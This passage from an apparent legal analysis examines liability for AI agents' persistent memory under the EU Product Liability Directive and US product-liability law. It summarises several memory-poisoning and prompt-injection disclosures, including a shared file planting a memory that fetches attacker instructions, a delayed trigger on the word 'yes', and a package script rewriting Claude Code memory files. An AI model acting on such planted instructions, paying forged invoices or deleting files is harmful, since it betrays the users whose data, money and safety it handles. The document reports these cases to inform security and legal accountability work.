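The ZombieAgent case went faster. Zvika Babo of Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025, Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Babo published the details on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had used connected services such as Gmail. But a shared file could still write to memory, and ChatGPT could still read its memory before opening Gmail.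 An attacker could use such a file to plant a memory entry that made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from the attacker's email before every answer.

Babo also altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. OpenAI's repair limited which links from emails ChatGPT may open, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. That stops data theft, but not bad advice based on a false medical history, which doesn't require any data to leave the account. Radware does not describe the repair, so OpenAI may have made other changes too.

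In October 2025, LayerX, a browser security firm, reported a flaw to OpenAI that let a malicious page exploit a user's ChatGPT login to send a forged request that wrote to memory. Web developers have known about such requests for decades and have standard protections against them, so a vendor sued over this kind of flaw could not defend itself by arguing that prompt injection is an unsolved research problem.

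### Reports to Google

Google's Gemini had a defence that ChatGPT lacked in 2024: it generally did not use its memory tool while processing untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this by delaying the tool's use. A document contained instructions for Gemini to save false facts once the user typed a common word such as "yes", and Gemini's summary of the document ended with a question that invited that answer. Gemini then treated the user's reply as permission and recorded the user's age as 102.

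Rehberger reported this in December 2024, more than a year after telling Google about the underlying trick. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. According to Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, its reasons were that an attacker would have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and that Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could be significant, but acknowledged that Gemini notifies users when it saves something. Google left open whether the product team would fix the flaw. Rehberger promised to add any news to his post, which mentions no fix.

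Both of Google's reasons are weaker now. People routinely give assistants documents from strangers, and a false memory entry can do far more harm in an agent that pays bills from memory than it could in a chatbot in early 2025. Nassi, Cohen and Yair listed permanent memory poisoning as one of five classes of threat in their study of Gemini assistants. The attacks they studied arrived through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and they note that people frequently see the risk from such attacks as low. Google's rating may have been defensible at the time, but a vendor that added payments without revisiting such a rating would struggle to defend it.

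Google reacted more strongly when a flaw exposed personal data. In *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, Tenable describes a web page that secretly added entries to a visitor's Google search history. Gemini later read the history to personalise its answers and treated the entries as the user's own searches, so they could make it reveal the user's saved memories and location. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025, and Google confirmed receipt the next day and paid a reward within a week. Google twice asked for more time before publication, withdrew the vulnerable model, and supplied details of the fix on 25 July.

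### Claude Code and Copilot

Researchers at Cisco attacked the memory of Claude Code. Claude offered to install the software packages a project needed, and the user agreed. A script in one package then overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed a setting so that memory would turn back on automatically. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret access key, Claude recommended a file in the project's shared code and gave no warning.

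Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that carry the most weight with the model. It also told the researchers that it considers the computer's user fully trusted, and that scripts running with the user's permissions are allowed by design to change memory. In its view, users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

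This defence is partly reasonable, because a malicious program with the user's permissions can steal or delete files without touching an agent's memory. It is weaker here because the agent itself proposed the installation and the bad advice reached projects unrelated to the package. The researchers noted that responsibility for such actions raises new liability questions but did not try to answer them.

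The repair gave memory files less authority but did not prevent a script from changing them. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Idan Habler, one of the researchers, called it the right fix for the path they had found and asked how many other agents still trust stored text implicitly. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* listed the flaw as repaired in April 2026.

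Microsoft gives less detail about its own assistant, Copilot. It says that it filters prompts, separates users' instructions from outside content and monitors for new attacks, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce reported behaviour. It does not list those cases or say when each behaviour stopped. An outsider cannot use this statement to check whether Copilot was safe on the particular day a court would ask about.

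### Notice and time to repair

A dated report with a working demonstration is good evidence that a vendor knew about a danger, however the vendor classified it. The table summarizes the published histories.

| Product and route | Full report | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, outside documents (Embrace The Red) | May 2024 | Closed as a safety issue; planting still possible in September 2024 |
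| ChatGPT for Mac, data leak (Embrace The Red) | June 2024 | Leak blocked after about three months |
| Gemini, uploaded document (Embrace The Red) | December 2024 | Low rating; no repair recorded |
| ChatGPT, web comments (Tenable) | 30 December 2024 | No repair after 11 weeks, when the log ends |
| Gemini, search history (Tenable) | 4 April 2025 | Model withdrawn; repair details after 16 weeks |
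| ChatGPT, shared file (Radware) | 26 September 2025 | Repair after 81 days |
| Claude Code, software package (Cisco) | Date not given | Memories removed from the system prompt |

These dates affect the argument about foreseeability. Even for a loss in early 2025, OpenAI could hardly argue that the known attacks needed special access, because by May 2024 it had a demonstration of one that needed only a document. Other vendors could have read Rehberger's posts once he published them. Like the poisoning experiments, these reports do little to help the consumers in cases 2 and 3.

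The repair times are less reliable. Apart from Rehberger's, the histories come from companies that sell security products or services. The histories record the correspondence but not the vendor's internal work, so OpenAI may have been working on Tenable's report while leaving the emails unanswered. Repairing one route may also leave others open. Pulipaka and colleagues still planted memories through the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude in 2026. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported that the method had also worked on Gemini and Copilot.

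These histories don't show how often customers are harmed or which product is safest. Researchers choose popular products and publish the attacks that succeed, so the many reports about ChatGPT may largely reflect its more than 800 million weekly users. A proper estimate would require counts of planted entries and the actions that resulted. Vendors store the memories, so they are best placed to count these, and Microsoft's review of email links suggests that a large vendor can at least count the attempts.

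## Product liability in the European Union

From 9 December 2026, European Union law makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm from defective software, meaning they must pay even if they were not careless. The rules come from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive. The new directive's articles are binding, and the numbered recitals before them explain its purpose and guide judges.

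The claimant has to prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two, but not what the vendor knew. Reports like Rehberger's and Tenable's therefore matter less here than in a negligence claim, though they remain useful against one of the vendor's defences.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The directive's definition of a product includes software, and recital 13 names AI systems as an example. The definition covers software that runs on the user's own computer and software that the vendor supplies as an online service. It also covers an agent offered free of charge if the vendor offers it in the course of business.

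Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. People who work on an agent like OpenClaw in this way would not be liable under the directive, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The exemption does not apply if a supplier takes personal data in return for the software and uses them for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

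The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it made, or puts their own name on it. A vendor that sells an agent under its own brand therefore cannot redirect an injured user's claim to the company that trained the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article for French businesses, draws the same conclusion. The model developer and the supplier of the memory software may also be liable, as manufacturers of defective components. The injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable.

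A vendor is liable for a component, such as a memory plug-in, that it supplied, approved or presented as part of its product. Making it technically possible to connect a plug-in, or recommending certain brands, does not by itself count as approval. If a user adds another company's memory plug-in and it corrupts the agent's notes, that company may be the only one liable.

A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the agent, or if it substantially modifies the agent outside the vendor's control and then supplies it to others. Ordinary use does not make a deployer a manufacturer, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses. Januschewsky's example is a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT and remains liable for errors in them under the existing rules.

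### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular user hoped for. Because the test concerns safety rather than fitness for use, an agent that forgets a user's favourite font is only a poor product, but it may be defective if it forgets the user's allergy.

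Judges must consider all the circumstances, including how the vendor presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it. If a vendor advertises the agent's memory as a way to plan meals around an allergy, users are entitled to expect a higher level of safety. A warning that the agent sometimes makes mistakes cannot by itself make a dangerous product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by lapses of concentration. A vendor therefore has to allow for a bookkeeper who approves the twentieth request of the day without reading it.

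Another circumstance is the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. This arguably includes saving notes, even though the model's parameters stay the same, because the article refers to the product, not the model, and an agent with six months of notes behaves differently from a new one. Recital 32 states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

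Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective, which matters for memory poisoning. The directive does not require perfect security, and a vendor can argue that the public knows that no agent resists every attack. That argument is stronger when the attack is new and elaborate than when it is simply a false statement in a document.

The existence of a better product does not in itself make another one defective, so Motwani's finding that some models acted on far more planted items than others would not be enough for the claimant to win. The claimant would also have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect more safety than the worse agent offered. Evidence that a simple confirmation step stops most wrong payments would help the claimant do so.

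### Faulty software or mere information

The vendor's best argument is based on Recital 13, under which information is not a product and the directive does not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A memory entry is usually a line of text in a file or database, so the vendor can argue that false content in an entry falls outside the directive.

In the Krone case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with false information under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, as reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* recounts, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), states that inaccurate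 health advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. Neither the publisher nor the printer was liable without fault.

The judges regarded the advice as a service, and the directive covers products. They also decided that the advice could not become part of the newspaper and make it defective, because a defect depends on characteristics inherent to the product, according to *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by the London barristers' chambers 2TG. The judges considered the advice unrelated to the printed paper.

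A vendor could compare its memory store to a newspaper and the false note to inaccurate advice printed in it. On this argument, the software saved the note, retrieved it and passed it to the model as designed, and the falsehood came from a forged invoice or a loosely worded remark. The vendor could add that Recital 16 makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as templates for 3D printers, by treating them as products, and that there is no similar exception for an agent's notes. It could also argue that if every false sentence in a database made the software defective, little would remain of the rule that information is not a product.

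The claimant would reply that the product is the agent, not the note, and that the agent stored an unsupported claim, treated it as trusted and acted on it without checking. Under Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". The reader in the horseradish case read the column and decided to follow it, whereas nobody reads the memory entry before an agent deletes a folder or orders a meal. A newspaper's paper and ink also stay the same whatever the column recommends, but an agent's behaviour depends on its memory. The way it writes, checks and uses memory is therefore arguably one of its inherent characteristics.

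Other parts of the directive support the claimant. Recital 17 gives live traffic data in a navigation system as an example of a related service, a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. Such a service counts as a component if it is under the manufacturer's control. This suggests that a stream of information can be part of a product, although the recital does not specify whether the data must be accurate or only delivered. The German government's bill to implement the directive, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*, gives the example of a navigation service that causes a crash by suddenly failing, rather than by supplying false information.

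The vendor can call manufacturing files a narrow exception to the exclusion of information. The claimant can reply that these files qualify as products because they control machines, as an agent's memory controls its actions. The claimant can also note that the exclusion appears only in a recital, which cannot override an article. This second argument has only modest force, because judges use recitals to interpret the articles, and the court in Krone reached a similar result without one.

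The claimant has the better argument when the agent itself acts on the false memory, but the vendor's position is much stronger when the agent only tells the user something and the user acts on it. Babo's demonstration, in which an altered medical history led ChatGPT to give harmful advice, is the second kind of case. Courthouse News quotes the Court as excluding inaccurate advice that "concerns the use of another physical item", which also describes much health advice from chatbots. A claimant could still argue that a columnist wrote the newspaper's advice, while an agent's advice is the product's own output.

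No court can yet have applied the new directive to an agent, so this remains open. Krone may also be a weaker precedent than it looks, because *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result but not with all of the Court's reasoning. For now, a claimant's lawyer would do well to focus mainly on the design rather than the false sentence, and the comparison of HERMES and OpenClaw is useful for that.

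### Which losses count

Even when an agent is clearly defective, compensation covers only the types of damage on a closed list, and only if a natural person (a human being, not a company) suffers the damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Property used privately, or both privately and for work | Yes |
| Property used only for work | No |
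| Data not used for work | Yes |
| Data used for work, even partly | No |
| Lost money without injury or damage to property or data | No |
| The defective product itself | No |

The rules cover property used for both personal and business purposes, such as a laptop, but not data used for both. According to Recital 22, covering such data could lead to too many lawsuits.

Where the list does apply, the claimant can recover all resulting material losses, such as medical costs, lost income or the cost of restoring files. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Small property damage claims have become easier because the old €500 deductible no longer applies. Germany's bill also removes the total cap on a manufacturer's liability for injuries.

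### Evidence in the vendor's hands

A user who sues over a corrupted memory will rarely have the records needed to explain it. Under the directive, once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. For an agent, this could include earlier copies of the memory, the conversation that produced an entry, and records of updates.

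The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from what it holds. This would help with very long logs like those in the study by Deng and colleagues, because a readable timeline of one memory entry would be far more useful to a judge than the full log.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can restrict access to trade secrets. A vendor that shows a need for evidence can also ask for the user's records, which in a case about an agent's memory may include private conversations.

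The largest gap concerns evidence that no longer exists, because the disclosure duty covers only what the defendant has at its disposal and the directive does not oblige vendors to keep old versions of a memory. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a claimant may be unable to get records from an outside memory supplier it has not sued. National law also governs disclosure before a lawsuit begins, so the directive does not help users who want to see the records before deciding whether to sue.

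If the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A missing log can be such a breach only if another law requires the product to keep one, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. An obvious malfunction also leads to the presumption, but few memory failures are as obvious as the directive's example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

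A further presumption is likely to matter most for agents. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of this complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works to show that they face difficulties.

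This rule weakens the argument that a language model might have made the same mistake by chance. An expert could replay the request several times with the false entry and with a corrected one, much as Jiang and colleagues did. If the harmful action appears mostly with the false entry, a causal link is likely, although not certain. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions, and its own logs would often be the best evidence. A court cannot order a vendor to produce a history of memory changes that it did not keep, but without that history the vendor has little evidence for a rebuttal.

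### Updates, outsiders and careless users

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence is of little use to the vendor of an online agent because it does not apply when the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control.

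It also does not apply when the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not require vendors to provide updates, but a vendor that leaves a dangerous memory flaw unfixed risks liability for the resulting harm. Reports from security researchers are therefore useful even without proof of carelessness, because they help to show which repair was missing and when it became possible.

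Vendors have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a vendor is not excused because its staff did not read a researcher's email. If the vendor keeps control of the agent after launch, the test also covers knowledge that becomes accessible during that control. Given the experiments published by the end of 2026, this defence would probably fail for memories planted through ordinary documents. It might still work for a defect caused by an unusual interaction between an update and one user's notes.

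Once a court has found an agent defective, an attacker's involvement does not reduce the vendor's liability to the injured person. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a security flaw. The vendor can still argue that its agent was not defective. The rule is a considerable advantage for claimants because attackers are often impossible to find.

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A vendor might make the same argument about a user who ignored a clear notice about a changed memory. Users can respond by citing the rule that manufacturers must allow for foreseeable inattention. The vendor's argument is weaker if it relied on a general settings page listing hundreds of memories than if it asked the user a specific question just before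 the agent acted.

No contract can exclude or limit these claims. A clause in the terms of service that caps compensation at the price of a year's subscription would not bind an injured consumer, although businesses can still divide the cost among themselves.

Time limits should seldom bar a claim when a memory causes harm weeks after the agent stored it. Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on sale.

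### The three cases under the directive

In case 3, the directive clearly covers the personal injury to the user whose agent forgot a nut allergy. The vendor's update removed the entry, so the vendor cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale. It would also struggle to describe the problem as false information, because the fault is in the software, which lost a true fact. A vendor that had encouraged people to store allergies would find it even harder to argue that nobody should rely on the agent's memory for meals.

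The claim would be hard to prove, because proof would normally require an earlier copy of the memory. The order history could also show that the allergy was once stored. Months of meals without nuts, followed by one with nuts soon after the update, would make a defect and a causal link likely even if the old memory is gone. It would not help the vendor much to reply that the allergy was still stored and the model failed to use it, because that may also be a defect.

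The vendor might also blame the restaurant for a careless label, but a third party's contribution would not reduce the compensation. A notice asking users to check their stored memories after the update might reduce it, depending on how clear the notice was and whether the user saw it in time.

The family photos in case 2 are private data, and the agent destroyed the only copy. The old directive would not have covered this loss. The information argument is stronger here than in case 3, because the agent acted on a false sentence about a backup. The consumer's best answer is that a safe agent would have checked that the backup existed, or asked, before permanently deleting the files. Neither step requires the agent to judge the truth of every note it stores.

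The vendor would probably argue that the consumer was at fault for allowing deletions and keeping no second copy. A court could reduce the compensation on that ground, but a request to free up disk space does not obviously include permission to destroy an irreplaceable archive.

Even a successful claim might bring little money. The directive covers the cost of recovering data, and Germany's bill lets the injured person demand that money instead of leaving the repair to the manufacturer. If no specialist can recover the photos, most of the family's loss is sentimental, and compensation for that depends on national law. The consumer would also have to show that the photos were not used for work. If some of them had appeared on a family business's website, the vendor could argue that those files, or perhaps the whole archive, fall outside the rules.

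In case 1, the firm would recover nothing under the directive. A company cannot claim because it is not a natural person. A sole trader could claim but would fail because the €18,000 is a pure economic loss, which recital 24 expressly excludes. The false bank details are corrupted data, but the firm cannot recover for them because it used them for work. Even a consumer whose agent paid a forged household bill would get nothing back on this basis.

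The directive therefore gives no remedy in the case best supported by the experiments. The rule that an attacker's involvement does not reduce liability would have helped the firm a great deal, but it applies only to losses the directive lists. The firm may still have a claim under its contract or under national negligence law, which the directive does not affect.

### Which agents the rules reach

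The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December". The old directive covered products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

The old rules still apply to earlier products, which may include many agents that people already use. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules. The consumer in case 2 may therefore have no claim if the agent went on sale in the summer of 2026.

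A later update can bring an older agent under the new rules if the update is a substantial modification, because the directive then treats the modified agent as a new product. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, the update must change the agent's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the vendor's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Adding a payment feature to a chatbot with memory might qualify, but a small repair would not. Under Recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification. Vendors that update their agents every few weeks can expect disputes about which version counts as a new product, and they hold the risk assessments that would settle those disputes.

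In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by an international law firm, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A consumer generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, because it is addressed to governments. In a country that misses the deadline, judges would have to apply the older national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

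Germany has since adopted its new law too. Parliament passed it on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, the consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, and on 4 December parliament's website still showed no government bill. Januschewsky advises software makers not to count on the delay, because the directive leaves governments little freedom over the content of their laws.

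Member states have some freedom in how they implement the directive, which could affect claims about agents. Finland intends to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a softer "excessive difficulties" test, which would make it easier for a claimant to benefit from the presumptions. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this.

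### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims that depend on fault, together with the new product liability rules. The directive would have given claimants a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the harm. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*.

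In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025), which also notes that the technology industry had pressed for simpler rules. The Parliament was divided. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal there, warned of a "Wild West". In May, however, the internal market committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

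The withdrawal became official in October 2025. In December, the Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

The argument over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive resumed in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In a debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to a phone charger maker, which has to pay for the damage if its charger explodes in someone's house. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

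Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Kokalari also argued that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors while the left demands more regulation. The Commission takes a similar view of the existing law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that earlier that month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

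Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules, which cover certain aspects of liability. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, contrasts this with the view of Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act. Benifei argues that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation.

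The split does not follow party lines exactly. In the same debate, Voss, from the same political family as Kokalari, proposed an international AI inspection system that would include liability requirements.

Benifei's point about fines is correct, and it weakens the claim that the AI Act is enough. The comparison with a phone charger is less convincing, because the new product liability rules already treat an agent that injures someone much like a faulty charger. The case for further legislation is stronger for lost money, losses to companies and harm from systems still in testing, which those rules don't cover.

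Reviving the withdrawn directive would only partly help the firm in case 1. The presumption could make it easier to prove that the vendor's carelessness caused the payment, but the firm would still have to prove the carelessness itself and find a national rule that compensates purely financial losses. The disclosure power would probably not apply, since an ordinary bookkeeping agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. A July 2025 study for the Parliament found both the new product rules and the withdrawn directive insufficient and proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. That proposal would probably not cover the bookkeeping agent either, for the same reason.

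## Product liability in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law that judges have developed case by case, so the outcome of a claim can depend on where the injured person lives. Frankfurt Kurnit, a New York law firm, says the question of who is responsible for an AI agent's actions is unsettled and expects courts to decide it under existing doctrines.

In most states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the product causes. Injured people usually add a negligence claim in case strict liability fails, but for that claim they must also prove that the company was careless.

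### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, distinguishes three kinds of product defect in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many state courts follow.

| Kind of defect | What the claimant must show | Example with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This unit departed from its intended design | An update wipes one user's allergy entry but works for everyone else |
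| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Any document can change a supplier's stored bank details |
| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The vendor does not tell users that an update may drop entries |

Manufacturing-defect claims fit ordinary software poorly because every customer receives the same code. With persistent memory, however, two customers' agents can behave differently after a few months. If an update deleted a claimant's allergy entry but kept other customers' entries, the claimant could argue that their agent departed from its intended design. The claimant would then not need to propose a better design, and the vendor could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. The vendor would answer that the update ran as written but handled an unusual note badly, which is a question of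 design. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides, covers both manufacturing and design claims against chatbots, but the complaints described below rely on design and warnings.

For a design claim, the Restatement requires a reasonable alternative design, meaning a specific change the vendor could have made that would have prevented or reduced the harm. The court weighs the added safety against the cost and any loss of usefulness, usually with the help of expert witnesses. Arguing that the agent should have remembered correctly is not enough. The confirmation rule that Motwani tested is much closer to what a court needs, because Motwani measured both the protection it provided and the extra questions it created for the user.

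California gives claimants a choice of two tests. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can have the design's risks weighed against its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This helps people injured by agents because vendors hold most of the results from testing their agents. The first test works only where ordinary people have some basis for an expectation. Few have a basis for expecting software to merge notes in a particular way, but most would expect an agent with a record of a user's nut allergy not to order that user nuts. In 2015, Florida's highest court also declined to require claimants to show that an alternative design was available.

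### Product, service or information

Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services, and vendors of AI systems prefer to call their systems services. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

In a 1991 case much like the Austrian one about horseradish, two people had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court in California held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. An agent's memory resembles a chart when the agent itself acts on an entry. The vendor could reply that a chart maker prints thousands of identical copies, while a memory entry is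 a single line of text that came from the user's remark or a stranger's invoice.

The best-known ruling on an AI chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional and real people. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

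On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case continue. She held that the app is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app itself rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia objected to the content of the conversations, but she also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She relied partly on a Florida case in which Lyft's ride-hailing app had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash.

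The companies also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech, because the companies had not explained why words produced by a language model should count. This defence should be even weaker for an agent that pays an invoice or deletes a folder, since neither act is meant to communicate anything.

Several of Conway's other rulings could matter to vendors of agents. She found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She also let the claim for failure to warn proceed, as well as a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing, because Garcia alleged that Google knew of the dangers from internal research and had supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies. A supplier of routine services would not be liable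 on that basis, but a model developer that knows about a particular memory flaw and helps a vendor build on it might be. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and, with Garcia's agreement, the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet.

In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, on terms they did not publish. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death.

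Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* goes further than Conway did. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents the case as part of a trend in which courts look at how a digital product works, first with social media and now with AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. The caution is sensible, since a trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind other courts. But surviving a motion to dismiss still helps claimants, who can then demand the vendor's internal records.

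Conway's distinction suggests how to word a complaint about corrupted memory. Alleging that the agent stored a false sentence challenges content. A claimant can instead challenge design by alleging that the agent stores outside text without marking its source and later pays money based on that text. As in Europe, the design argument is strongest when the agent itself acted on the entry.

Vendors may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that plaintiffs and state attorneys general already frame chatbot claims as design defects to avoid this protection. The defense looks weak for memory poisoning because the complaint is that the agent stored and acted on a stranger's text, not that it showed the text to readers. It also looks weak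 in cases 2 and 3, where no outsider supplied any information.

### Memory in the lawsuits against OpenAI

Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* comes closest to challenging memory as a design feature. The firm represents the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model with features meant to create psychological dependence, including "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details", human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with the user.

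Memory has a smaller role in the formal design-defect claim, in which Edelson PC alleges conflicting instructions about suicide, a failure to end dangerous conversations automatically, and "engagement-maximizing features", which presumably include memory. No court has found these allegations to be true.

On the parents' account, ChatGPT's memory worked as OpenAI intended, and this was part of the danger. The complaint does not allege that ChatGPT remembered something false, as a claimant harmed by a corrupted memory would. A vendor could use this contrast in its defence, because an agent that stores fewer intimate details to avoid cases like Raine may also lose health information that another user relies on. Garcia (2025) raised a similar objection to memory in testimony to the US Senate, describing chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

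One argument in the complaint would transfer well to corrupted memory. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI already made ChatGPT refuse certain requests outright, such as those that would infringe copyright, but chose not to do the same for conversations about suicide. A vendor can't easily call a safeguard impractical if it uses that safeguard elsewhere in the same product. A lawyer in case 1 could look for a similar inconsistency, such as an agent that asks for approval before sending an email but not before paying into a new account.

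Many similar suits have followed. In February 2026, the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review, which summarises the allegations as a "sycophantic design", missing safety features and a rushed launch. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, reports in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact. By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service. The Focal still described that as a central legal question, so Conway's answer has not settled the matter in California.

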